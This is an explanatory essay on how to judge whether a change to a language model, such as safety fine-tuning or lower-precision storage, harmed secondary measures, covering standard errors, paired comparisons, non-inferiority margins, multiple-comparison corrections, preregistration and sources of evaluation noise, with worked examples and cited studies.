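# Judging the side effects of a change to a language model from few trials

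## What a secondary measure is, and why few trials mislead

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training. Developers usually change a model after training it. They may train it further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) so that it refuses dangerous requests or writes more briefly, or store its weights at lower precision so that it runs faster. The primary measure is the score they want the change to improve. A secondary measure is any other property they check in case the change affected it too, such as how well the model solves maths problems or whether it admits ignorance. The same property can be primary or secondary depending on the purpose of the change, so maths accuracy is a secondary measure for a safety fine-tune but the primary measure for a maths fine-tune.

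Safety training can have a side effect large enough to see without statistics. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals. Their primary measure, the share of 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, also fell, from 91.6% to 48.8%.

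When developers compress a model, the primary measure is memory or speed, and accuracy is a secondary measure they hope to leave unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of storing weights at lower precision on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips in opposite directions offset each other, so accuracy can stay steady while many answers change.

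Training a model's style can also change its other behaviour. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to give short, plain answers and found that this also changed how often the model abstained on questions that gave too little information to answer.

### Where the worry comes from

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost in making an AI system safe or well behaved. The forum post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, and the spread of the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes, meaning regressions against an unaligned baseline, from the money spent on alignment work and the time it adds before release. Of the three, only performance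 taxes show up in secondary measures.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure a side effect. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each request and compared coding scores with and without them. Their small models did worse with the conversations, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights did somewhat better. On Lambada, a language benchmark, adding the conversations slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes, though formatting details changed the scores much more.

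Three months later the term appeared in work on training from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They found that performance fell on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, on a test of common-sense text completion and on translation from French to English, and called the loss an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training objective back in. Han later credited the InstructGPT paper, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credited Askell and colleagues with the first study.

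"Safety tax" has since become a common synonym, and some definitions assume that a drop in performance always occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) states that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) allows that there may be no drop, but counts any drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model as a tax, however small. That definition works for the model's true performance, which nobody observes, but it is unreliable for measured scores, because a change with no effect will put the new score below the old one in nearly half of all studies.

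### Fifty maths questions

Take an invented case. A team fine-tunes a model to flatter its users less, so flattery is the primary measure, and it improves. The team also puts the same 50 maths questions to the model before and after the fine-tune, once each. The model gets 40 right before (80%) and 37 right after (74%). Question by question, the results look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
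|---|---|---|
| Right before | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong before | 1 | 9 |

So the model lost four questions and gained one. Did the fine-tune damage its maths?

Nobody cares about these 50 questions for their own sake. They stand in for all the similar questions that the team could have asked, and another 50 would have given another score, a hazard that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes as the "luck of the draw". The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. When a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

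$$\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

For 40 right out of 50, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, which is only slightly less than the 6-point drop that worries the team.

A confidence interval is a range around the measured score, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval, which Miller uses, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. Before the fine-tune, the model scored 80%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 91%.

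But the team wants an interval for the change. If it treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 8.4 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 22 points to a gain of 10. But both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the team can make a paired comparison, question by question. The result was the same on 45 of the 50 questions, and pairing removes the variation in difficulty between questions, which reduces the standard error to 4.4 points. The interval now runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 3, about half as wide, from the same data. Miller explains that pairing helps to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. Anthropic puts the correlation between leading models' question scores at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. In the invented case it is 0.73, as one might expect for a model and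 its own fine-tuned version.

With only five flipped questions, this interval is approximate. The same data give an exact p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the change had no effect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compute it from the flipped questions only. If the fine-tune did nothing, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Five flips then include four or more losses in 6 of 32 equally likely outcomes, so the p-value is 0.19. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, though Kübler and colleagues remark that there is no deeper reason for this threshold.

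When a change does no harm, a threshold of 0.05 limits false alarms, or "significant" losses, to at most one study in twenty. It does not limit missed effects, where the loss is real but the test fails to find it, and these are common with 50 questions. Suppose the fine-tune lowers the true score by 6 points, because the model loses 8% of all such questions and gains 2%. The coin-toss test would then detect the loss in only about 18% of studies. With five flips, the result would be significant only if all five were losses.

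### Why secondary measures suffer most

A primary measure based on 50 questions would have the same standard error. It seldom causes the same trouble, because developers train directly towards it and keep the changes that move it, so the effect is usually large. Han's fine-tune cut the share of answers with bullet points from 97.3% to 0.6%, while the rate at which the model answered ambiguous questions rose by 0.82 points on average. Developers also spend most of the budget on the one or few primary measures the project exists to improve, which leaves the many possible side effects to share the rest.

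In the analysis by Kübler and colleagues, the chance of detecting a drop depends on the size of the drop multiplied by the square root of the number of questions. Other things being equal, a side effect half as large therefore needs four times as many questions, but it is usually tested on fewer.

Huang and colleagues' study shows the imbalance in one of its less drastic results. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on SafeChain, a gentler set of safety examples that includes long chains of reasoning. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points even without pairing, so the improvement is about fourteen standard errors. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, or from 12 problems to 9. The unpaired standard error of that drop is about 12 points, larger than the drop itself. On MATH500, accuracy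 fell only 4.2 points, from 91.6% to 87.4%, but with 500 problems the standard error is 1.9 points, so this smaller drop is much better evidence of a loss in accuracy.

The results table gives each of these scores as a single number, and the average weights the three reasoning benchmarks equally. Of the 7.09-point drop in average reasoning accuracy, 3.33 points come from three AIME problems. On another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, by 1.01 points. The reported percentages are consistent with the 198-question version of GPQA, on which 1.01 points is two questions. Huang and colleagues argue that the trade-off also holds for this model, partly because the safety gain was smaller too. Their general finding still holds, because the short refusals did more damage than sampling error could explain. Their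 claim that the gentler SafeChain data reduces reasoning accuracy in every model they tried is much weaker.

Small side effects can be measured. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the working memory of Llama-3.1 8B, an openly available model, and its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79%. When they treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, they could not distinguish the drop from noise. When they paired the scores by question, the p-value was about 0.00002. They had many questions and the results for each one, but a team that checks a side effect with leftover budget often has neither.

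### Worse, not worse, or undecided

To judge the interval for a change, a team needs a margin: the largest loss that it declares, in advance, too small to matter. The comparison can then end in three verdicts. If the whole interval lies below zero, the secondary measure is worse. If the whole interval lies above the largest tolerable loss, the measure is not worse by more than the margin. If the interval includes zero and also reaches losses beyond the margin, the comparison is undecided. (A very large study can return the first two verdicts together, when a loss is real and too small to matter.)

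In the flattery case, the drop from 40 to 37 doesn't settle whether the fine-tune lowered the secondary measure. The interval includes both a gain of 3 points and a loss of 15, and a loss of 15 is larger than any margin a sensible team would choose.

Researchers often describe such a result as "no significant difference". This means only that chance could explain the result, though readers often take it to mean that nothing happened. With few questions, the data still allow a large loss. Even if the model had scored exactly 40 both times, losing two correct answers and gaining two, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 8. On a small test, a harmless change nearly always produces "no significant difference", and a moderately harmful one usually does too.

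*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports its inconclusive results honestly. It compares several training methods, with three training runs each, on 128 held-out tasks and uses a margin of 3 points in either direction. One method scored 7.0 points below another and 2.3 points below its own control. The paper reports both comparisons as inconclusive and states that neither established equivalence. The smallest effects that the planned comparisons could reliably detect ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points, so they could not have supported a verdict about a 3-point margin.

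Many studies are less careful. Kübler and colleagues point to a large study of compression that calls an 8-bit format "effectively lossless" based on the difference between average accuracies. They also object to Dutta and colleagues calling differences of up to 2% negligible, because that limit is arbitrary and ignores the error in the estimates; with enough questions, a drop of that size is often clear evidence of harm. It is hard to say how often authors report an undecided result as "not worse", because most don't give readers the information needed to tell the two apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

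A team that wants to report "not worse" has to test for it. The appropriate test starts from the assumption that the loss is larger than the margin, and the team may reject that assumption only when the data make it implausible. Data from 50 questions are rarely enough to do that.

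## Fixing the question, the measures and the margins before the runs

The amount of data a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. "The fine-tune damages maths" may refer to the one set of weights the team is about to release, or to whatever the same training recipe would produce next time. It may refer to the 50 questions in the test, or to maths questions in general. Each version of the claim needs different data, and a team that chooses its version after seeing the scores can usually find one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

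### This checkpoint or the recipe

A team deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint needs to test only that checkpoint. But a paper that recommends a fine-tuning method, or attributes a side effect to one, makes a claim about the training recipe. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the model sees the examples, so a second run with a different random seed produces a different checkpoint. If the first checkpoint answers three fewer maths questions correctly than the model did before fine-tuning, the second might answer just as many as before, or seven fewer. Testing the first checkpoint on ten thousand questions would measure it very precisely, but the results would still come from a single training run.

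The same limit applies to changes that involve no training. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) shifted models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, along a fixed direction. This raised or lowered the models' likelihood of proposing harmful tool calls, which are requests to operate other software (one such call filtered out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods). They fitted each direction once, from 35 scenarios, and state that their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty of the fitting, although another 35 scenarios would have given somewhat different directions. The intervals therefore apply to these particular directions and are weaker evidence of what the method would do if someone else applied it.

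### These questions or all questions like them

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a test's fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The agency's statisticians estimated both for a range of leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

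The standard error depends on whether the team's claim is about these 50 maths questions or about all similar questions. Suppose the original model always gets 35 of the 50 right, always gets 5 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time, so its expected score is 80%. If the team asks each question once, the standard error is 3.2 points for a claim about these 50 questions and 5.7 points for a claim about all similar questions. If it asks each question ten times, the first figure falls to 1.0 point, but the second falls only to 4.8. More repeats could not bring the second figure below 4.7, because the team would still have only 50 questions.

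Some tests concern only a fixed set of requests. For example, a company may keep a list of requests that earlier versions of its model got wrong, and check whether the new version gets them right. But most secondary measures use a sample of questions to estimate how the model does on a wider set. In the flattery case, the interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 3 applies to this checkpoint on all similar questions.

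| The claim is about | Chance enters through | So the team needs more |
|---|---|---|
| this checkpoint on these questions | the model's varying answers | repeats |
| this checkpoint on all similar questions | the choice of questions, and the varying answers | questions |
| the recipe on these questions | the training run, and the varying answers | training runs |
| the recipe on all similar questions | all of these | training runs and questions |

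A large number of responses can come from only a few questions. Bonás and colleagues collected 800 responses for each main condition, but these came from 40 scenarios, each run four times in each of five languages. They note that the repeats and translations "do not supply 800 independent cases". Some scenarios were also closely related, so they grouped the scenarios into 19 families and computed their intervals by resampling whole families.

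### Ranking the measures

Testing a model on one more property takes little effort, so teams tend to collect dozens of secondary measures and then report the ones that moved. Drug companies face the same temptation because a clinical trial records many outcomes, called endpoints. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, sorts endpoints into three ranks before the trial begins. Primary endpoints establish that the drug works. Secondary endpoints support that finding or demonstrate a further benefit. All other endpoints are exploratory, and they need no statistical correction because they generally support no conclusions.

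The flattery team can divide its secondary measures in the same way, into a few that could change its decision and the rest, which are exploratory. A measure belongs in the first group if the team can name a result that would stop the release. The team might put maths, coding, translation, refusals of harmless requests, and willingness to admit ignorance in that group, and treat answer length, tone and thirty other properties as exploratory. A change in an exploratory measure is a reason to run a new test on it, but is not yet a finding.

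The FDA advises keeping the list of secondary endpoints short, because each addition can make it harder to demonstrate an effect on any of the others. However, rarity is a poor reason to leave an outcome out. A company can list death as a secondary endpoint because of its importance, even when it expects too few deaths in the trial for adequate power. A language model's rare but grave failures should be listed as secondary measures for the same reason.

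Ranking also allows a simple way of testing called the fixed-sequence method. The company lists its endpoints in order and tests each at the full 5% level, but moves on to the next only if the drug succeeded on the previous one. For example, the company might have to show that a heart drug reduces hospital admissions before it may test whether the drug prolongs life. This keeps the overall risk of a false claim at 5%, because to make one the company must get past the first endpoint on which the drug has no effect, and it has a 5% chance of doing that.

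Testing in a fixed order suits a team that wants to build up a favourable claim, for example that flattery fell, then that maths did not get worse by more than the margin, then the same for coding. It works poorly for finding harm. In the flattery case, the p-value for a loss in maths was 0.19. If the team had tested for harm in a fixed order, starting with maths, it would have stopped at that result and never formally tested the other four measures.

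### Choosing the margin from consequences

The size of a margin should depend on the effects a loss of that size would have. Under the European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), companies should justify a margin by its effect on patients. For a safety outcome, the margin could be an acceptable increase in risk. Drug companies can look to earlier trials in the same disease for differences that doctors judged irrelevant. People testing language models have less precedent to use. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many metrics.

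For a capability such as maths, the team can set the margin without using test scores. Suppose users ask the flattery team's model 10,000 maths questions a day, and the staff who check its answers have time to correct 200 more mistakes a day. Beyond that, wrong answers would start to reach users. Since 200 is 2% of 10,000, the margin for maths is 2 points.

The team also needs a margin for a harmful error. Users ask 20,000 questions a month about combining medicines, and the original model leaves out a necessary warning in 1% of its answers, or 200 a month. The team's medical advisers will accept at most 20 more a month, so the margin is 0.1 percentage points. Reusing the 2-point margin for maths would have allowed 400 more missing warnings a month, for a total of 600, three times the original number.

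A 50-question test cannot check a margin of 0.1 points, because a single answer moves the score by 2 points. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to widen a margin until the test can meet it, and says that a company whose trial cannot meet the margin should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. The agency also rejects wider margins based on benefits that a company only hopes for. The flattery team may eventually decide that less flattery is worth some loss in maths, but it should measure both before deciding.

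Meeting a margin chosen after the results proves little, because every interval fits inside some margin. If the interval reaches a loss of 15 points, a team could declare a loss of 16 points tolerable. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing margins afterwards, because a company can hardly show that the data did not influence its choice.

Bonás and colleagues fitted their directions in two ways, using labels from either the model's own responses or those of a compressed copy, and wanted to know whether the two worked equally well. Their planned tests found no significant difference, and they rightly wrote that this established neither superiority nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested an equivalence margin of 7 points in either direction. All five intervals that the team computed to test equivalence fell inside it. But they labelled the analysis exploratory,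 because they had already inspected the main outcomes and had no independent reason to think 7 points negligible.

They were right to be cautious, because one interval reached 5.47 points and that comparison would have failed with a margin of 5 points. On one model, Ministral-3-8B, the interventions changed the rate of harmful calls by only about 6 or 7 points in total. With a margin of 7 points, a direction that worked could therefore pass as equivalent to one that did nothing. The European Medicines Agency guards against this by asking for margins considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective accepted treatment.

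The same paper contains a limit on lost capability that could be mistaken for a margin. The researchers accepted an intervention strength only if accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks fell by at most 5 points on 86 development cases. But they compared this limit with the measured drop alone, without an interval. A setting passed with a net loss of four cases and failed with five, although chance could easily produce either result. They note that passing this check does not establish non-inferiority. They used it to rule out bad settings. On a separate set of 914 cases, the changes in accuracy later ranged from a loss of 2.84 points to a gain of 1.20.

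### Many measures at once

The limit of one false alarm in twenty holds for a single test. With many measures, the risk that at least one gives a false alarm grows quickly. If a change leaves 20 independent measures unaffected and the team tests each at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

In a similar calculation, the FDA shows that if each of ten independent endpoints has a 2.5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. When measures are correlated, as maths and coding scores probably are, adding more still raises the risk, but usually by less.

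The Bonferroni method, the simplest correction, divides the 5% equally among the measures, so with five measures each needs a p-value below 0.01. This correction can change whether a result counts as significant. In one of Bonás and colleagues' experiments on Ministral-3-8B, an intervention reduced harmful calls by 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.1. After they corrected for all 18 planned comparisons, the interval reached zero.

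Holm's procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of measures. If it is below that threshold, the team compares the next with 0.05 divided by the number of measures left, and continues this way until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however the measures are correlated.

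The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged measures. The team sorts its *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*. It then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flags that measure and every one before it. The guarantee holds for independent measures and for many positively correlated ones.

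Suppose the flattery team tests its five chosen measures for a loss and gets these p-values:

| Measure | p-value | Holm threshold | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.004 | 0.0100 | worse | 0.01 | worse |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.012 | 0.0125 | worse | 0.02 | worse |
| Coding | 0.020 | 0.0167 | stop | 0.03 | worse |
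| Translation | 0.045 | – | – | 0.04 | – |
| Maths | 0.190 | – | – | 0.05 | – |

Without correction, four measures would count as worse. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three, Holm two, and Bonferroni only one, since a p-value of 0.012 is above its threshold of 0.01. A team that chose its correction after seeing the p-values could therefore report anywhere from one to four side effects from the same data.

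A re-analysis of a public leaderboard shows the same sensitivity. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing models statistically and tries it on a table of nine models from 2024, with their accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of models, including pairs that nobody would report. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

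This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it sounds. The table gives only averages, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' scores as independent. He points out that a paired comparison would probably be more sensitive, and he calls three an upper bound on the number of gaps that fail the test. Those three fail only because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Their uncorrected p-values, calculated from the published accuracies, are between about 0.02 and 0.03, and all 36 gaps would have passed under Benjamini-Hochberg. Still, gaps of about a point are borderline even with 14,042 questions, and many secondary measures use only fifty.

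### Correcting tests for harm

It is not obvious that a team looking for side effects should correct for multiple comparisons. A correction requires stronger evidence before the team can call a result worse, so the team raises fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a certain loss at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction across 20 measures lowers that chance to about 37%, and the team would need slightly more than twice as many questions to bring it back to 80%.

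The argument for correcting is that false alarms also do harm. With 20 uncorrected tests, nearly two thirds of harmless changes would set off at least one alarm. The team would hold back good models or spend weeks investigating side effects that don't exist, and would probably stop taking alarms seriously eventually. The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints covers safety outcomes that a company tests as hypotheses, but not other safety analyses.

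But the FDA says it controls errors to prevent false *favourable* conclusions, such as a claim that a useless drug works. In a search for harm, the false favourable conclusion is that nothing was lost. Correcting for multiple measures reduces false alarms but makes missing a real loss more likely. It also creates a bad incentive, because a team could make damage to maths harder to detect by adding fifteen irrelevant measures to its list.

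Whether to correct for testing many measures should depend on what the team will do with the result. If it wants to publish a claim that a recipe damages translation, and it found the damage by searching through 20 measures, it should correct. If an alarm only leads to a second look, the team can leave the first round uncorrected and repeat the flagged tests on new questions. For a harmless change, the chance that the same measure gives a false alarm in both rounds is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Over 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one such repeated false alarm is 4.9%, about the same as with Bonferroni. A real loss that each round detects with 80% probability is detected in both rounds 64% of the time, compared with 37% in a single round with Bonferroni correction. The second round requires little extra testing, since a harmless change will on average trigger a false alarm on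 only one of the 20 measures.

A team that wants to claim "not worse" on every one of its chosen measures needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure defeats the claim. But requiring every measure to pass reduces statistical power. In the FDA's example, a drug that must succeed on two independent endpoints, with an 80% chance on each, has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. With five such measures, the chance would be 33%. The FDA does not accept looser thresholds to make up for the lost power, so the team has to collect more data.

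### Writing the plan down

These choices protect against wishful reading only if the team can prove it made them before seeing the results. Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, where others can later check it. McKinney and colleagues recommend that evaluators of medical language models state their objective, endpoints and hypotheses beforehand in a protocol or analysis plan, and mention fixing pass marks in advance as an option. The FDA also wants every planned analysis listed, because adding one later brings back the problem of multiple tests.

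One page would be enough for the flattery team's plan. The team would name the checkpoint, specify that the claim covers all similar questions, and list the five measures with a margin and the reason for each. It would also give the number of questions and repeats, the test and any correction, and the result that would stop the release.

A dated plan proves less here than in medicine, because a team can quickly test a model, look at the scores and then write a plan that fits them. A team can reduce this risk by keeping back a set of questions that nobody has used during development. Bonás and colleagues had used their final scenarios in earlier screening and had seen some of the outcomes, so they say the later results are not an independent replication. Plans may still change for good reasons, such as a broken scoring script. The team should then also report the planned analysis and label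 the new one as added afterwards, as Bonás and colleagues did with their 7-point margin.

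## Finding where the variation comes from

If the flattery team asked the original model its 50 maths questions again, the model would probably not score exactly 40, because some of its answers would change. The choice of questions, the training run, the hardware and the grader can also change the score. More repeats reduce only some of this variation, so the team should find out which source is largest before collecting more data.

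### Separating questions from answers

The score on a single question, asked once, varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it is convenient here because the variances of independent sources add up.) With *A* for the score on a question, *x* for the question and *ε* for the chance in the model's answer, the law is

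$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]] + \mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$$

The first term on the right, which Wang calls data noise, measures how much the model's average score over endless repeats of each question differs between questions. The second term, prediction noise, is the variation between repeats of the same question, averaged over all questions. Dividing a variance by the number of questions and then taking the square root gives a standard error.

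In the earlier example, where the original model is uncertain about only 10 of the 50 questions, the total variance is 0.16, of which 0.11 is data noise and 0.05 is prediction noise. Repeating each question reduces only the prediction noise.

A single pass through the questions shows the team how many the model got right, but not how many of those answers were reliable and how many were lucky. A second pass lets the team estimate this. The two passes can disagree only on the ten uncertain questions, and they will disagree on about half of those, so the team should expect about five answers to flip between right and wrong even if the model has not changed. Five answers also flipped after the fine-tune, so the number of flips is no evidence that the fine-tune affected the model's maths, though the imbalance between four losses and one gain might be.

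Rerunning the same questions cannot expose data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers. On a set of 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Every rerun would put the second model ahead by two questions. But a score near 50 has a standard deviation of 5 questions across different sets of 100, so a new set could easily reverse the order.

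The test material can vary even when the questions stay the same. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how often a model gave in to wrong answers that other models endorsed, over 400 questions. Drawing new wrong answers for those models to endorse changed the rate from 75.75% to 78% and then to 79.5%. Rerunning a flattery test with a single set of misleading prompts would not reveal this variation.

The other sources also need their own kinds of repetition:

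| What the team repeats | Variation it reveals | Variation it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions on the same server | The model's answers | Questions, server, grader's bias, training run |
| The test with new questions | Questions and answers together | Server, grader's bias, training run |
| The test on other hardware | Server and answers together | Questions, grader's bias, training run |
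| The grading, with the same grader | The grader's inconsistency | The grader's bias, and everything before grading |
| The grading, with other graders | Differences between graders | Errors that all the graders share |
| The training, with a new seed | Training run and answers together | Questions, server, grader's bias |

The team can estimate data noise from the spread of scores within one set of questions, which is the basis of the usual standard error. Estimating the variation between training runs takes more than one run, because one checkpoint contains no information about how much another would differ.

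### How much pairing and averaging help

Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. One of the benchmarks was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For two typical models that each get about half of them right, Wang gives the smallest measured difference that would count as significant at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
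|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, but together they lower it to between 2 and 4. They remove different sources of noise, so a team that does only one still has all the noise from the other source.

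Wang found a similar gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software bug. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one appeared to stay ahead throughout. An unpaired analysis could not establish which was better. A paired comparison with one answer per task gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run, the z-score rose to 3.5.

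The size of that rise is plausible. In these training curves, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from variation in the answers, so averaging over five answers should raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6. But the result applies only to these two training runs, not to the methods behind them.

Wang found that, on most benchmarks, prediction noise exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. Pairing removes even more of the data noise in side-effect measurements, because a fine-tune usually resembles its original more closely than two unrelated models resemble each other. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the flattery case, the paired standard error is 4.4 points and the single-model one is 5.7, so the rule would have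 overestimated the paired error by 1.3 points.

All of Wang's measurements come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds for other measures. A team that averages scores is also defining "worse" as less likely to answer correctly on a single try. Suppose one model gets every question right 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. Their average scores differ by 30 points, yet if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score nearly 100%. A fine-tune can therefore lower the average by making answers less consistent without removing the underlying ability, though users who ask only once would still notice the loss.

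### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle every repeat should be identical. Teams often use temperature 0 hoping for a stable score.

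Even if repeats became identical, the score would not necessarily be a better estimate. On CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at temperature 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. When repeats are identical, a model that would have got an uncertain question right half the time gets it always right or always wrong, so the score depends more on which questions are in the test.

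Scores can vary even between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. With one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. Someone who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could therefore have reported a side effect of 5 points.

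At temperature 0, the same model and scaffold gave scores from 19.8% to 25.2%. For all six pairs of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature, and for several it was larger.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests into batches. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

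Bjarnason and colleagues followed one such case at temperature 0. Two runs of Qwen3-32B had to change the same part of Django, a web framework, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one proposed searching for a particular piece of code, and the other proposed checking Django's source code. The first searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, runs typically diverged at the 56th token at temperature 0 instead of the 5th, which makes little difference in a long task.

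Short answers leave less room for such divergence. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refused harmful requests and found an average flip rate between repeats of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Temperature 0 reduced the variation in that test but left enough to matter when there are few trials.

Temperature can also change the average. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 with one scaffold and 20.4% at temperature 0. If users will run a model at temperature 1.0, a test at temperature 0 can misstate the performance they will get.

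Fixing the sampling seed may not remove all the variation. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that seeded sampling in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, is not exactly reproducible when the server batches requests. Across three runs of each of two models with different seeds, the main success rates had standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. But one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, complied with injected instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time, a rate measured on fewer cases. Results also varied more on a small test in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), where three runs of a safety method refused 49, 45 and 40 of the 62 requests (79.0%, 72.6% and 64.5%). On two larger sets combined, the refusal rate stayed within 0.7 points of the main run.

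The spread between runs doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The full standard error for 500 tasks at that score is 2.1 points. Since 2.1² is about twice 1.5², about half the variance comes from the choice of tasks, and ten runs on the same tasks cannot measure it. For this reason, Wang objects to benchmarks that use the spread between runs as their only error bar.

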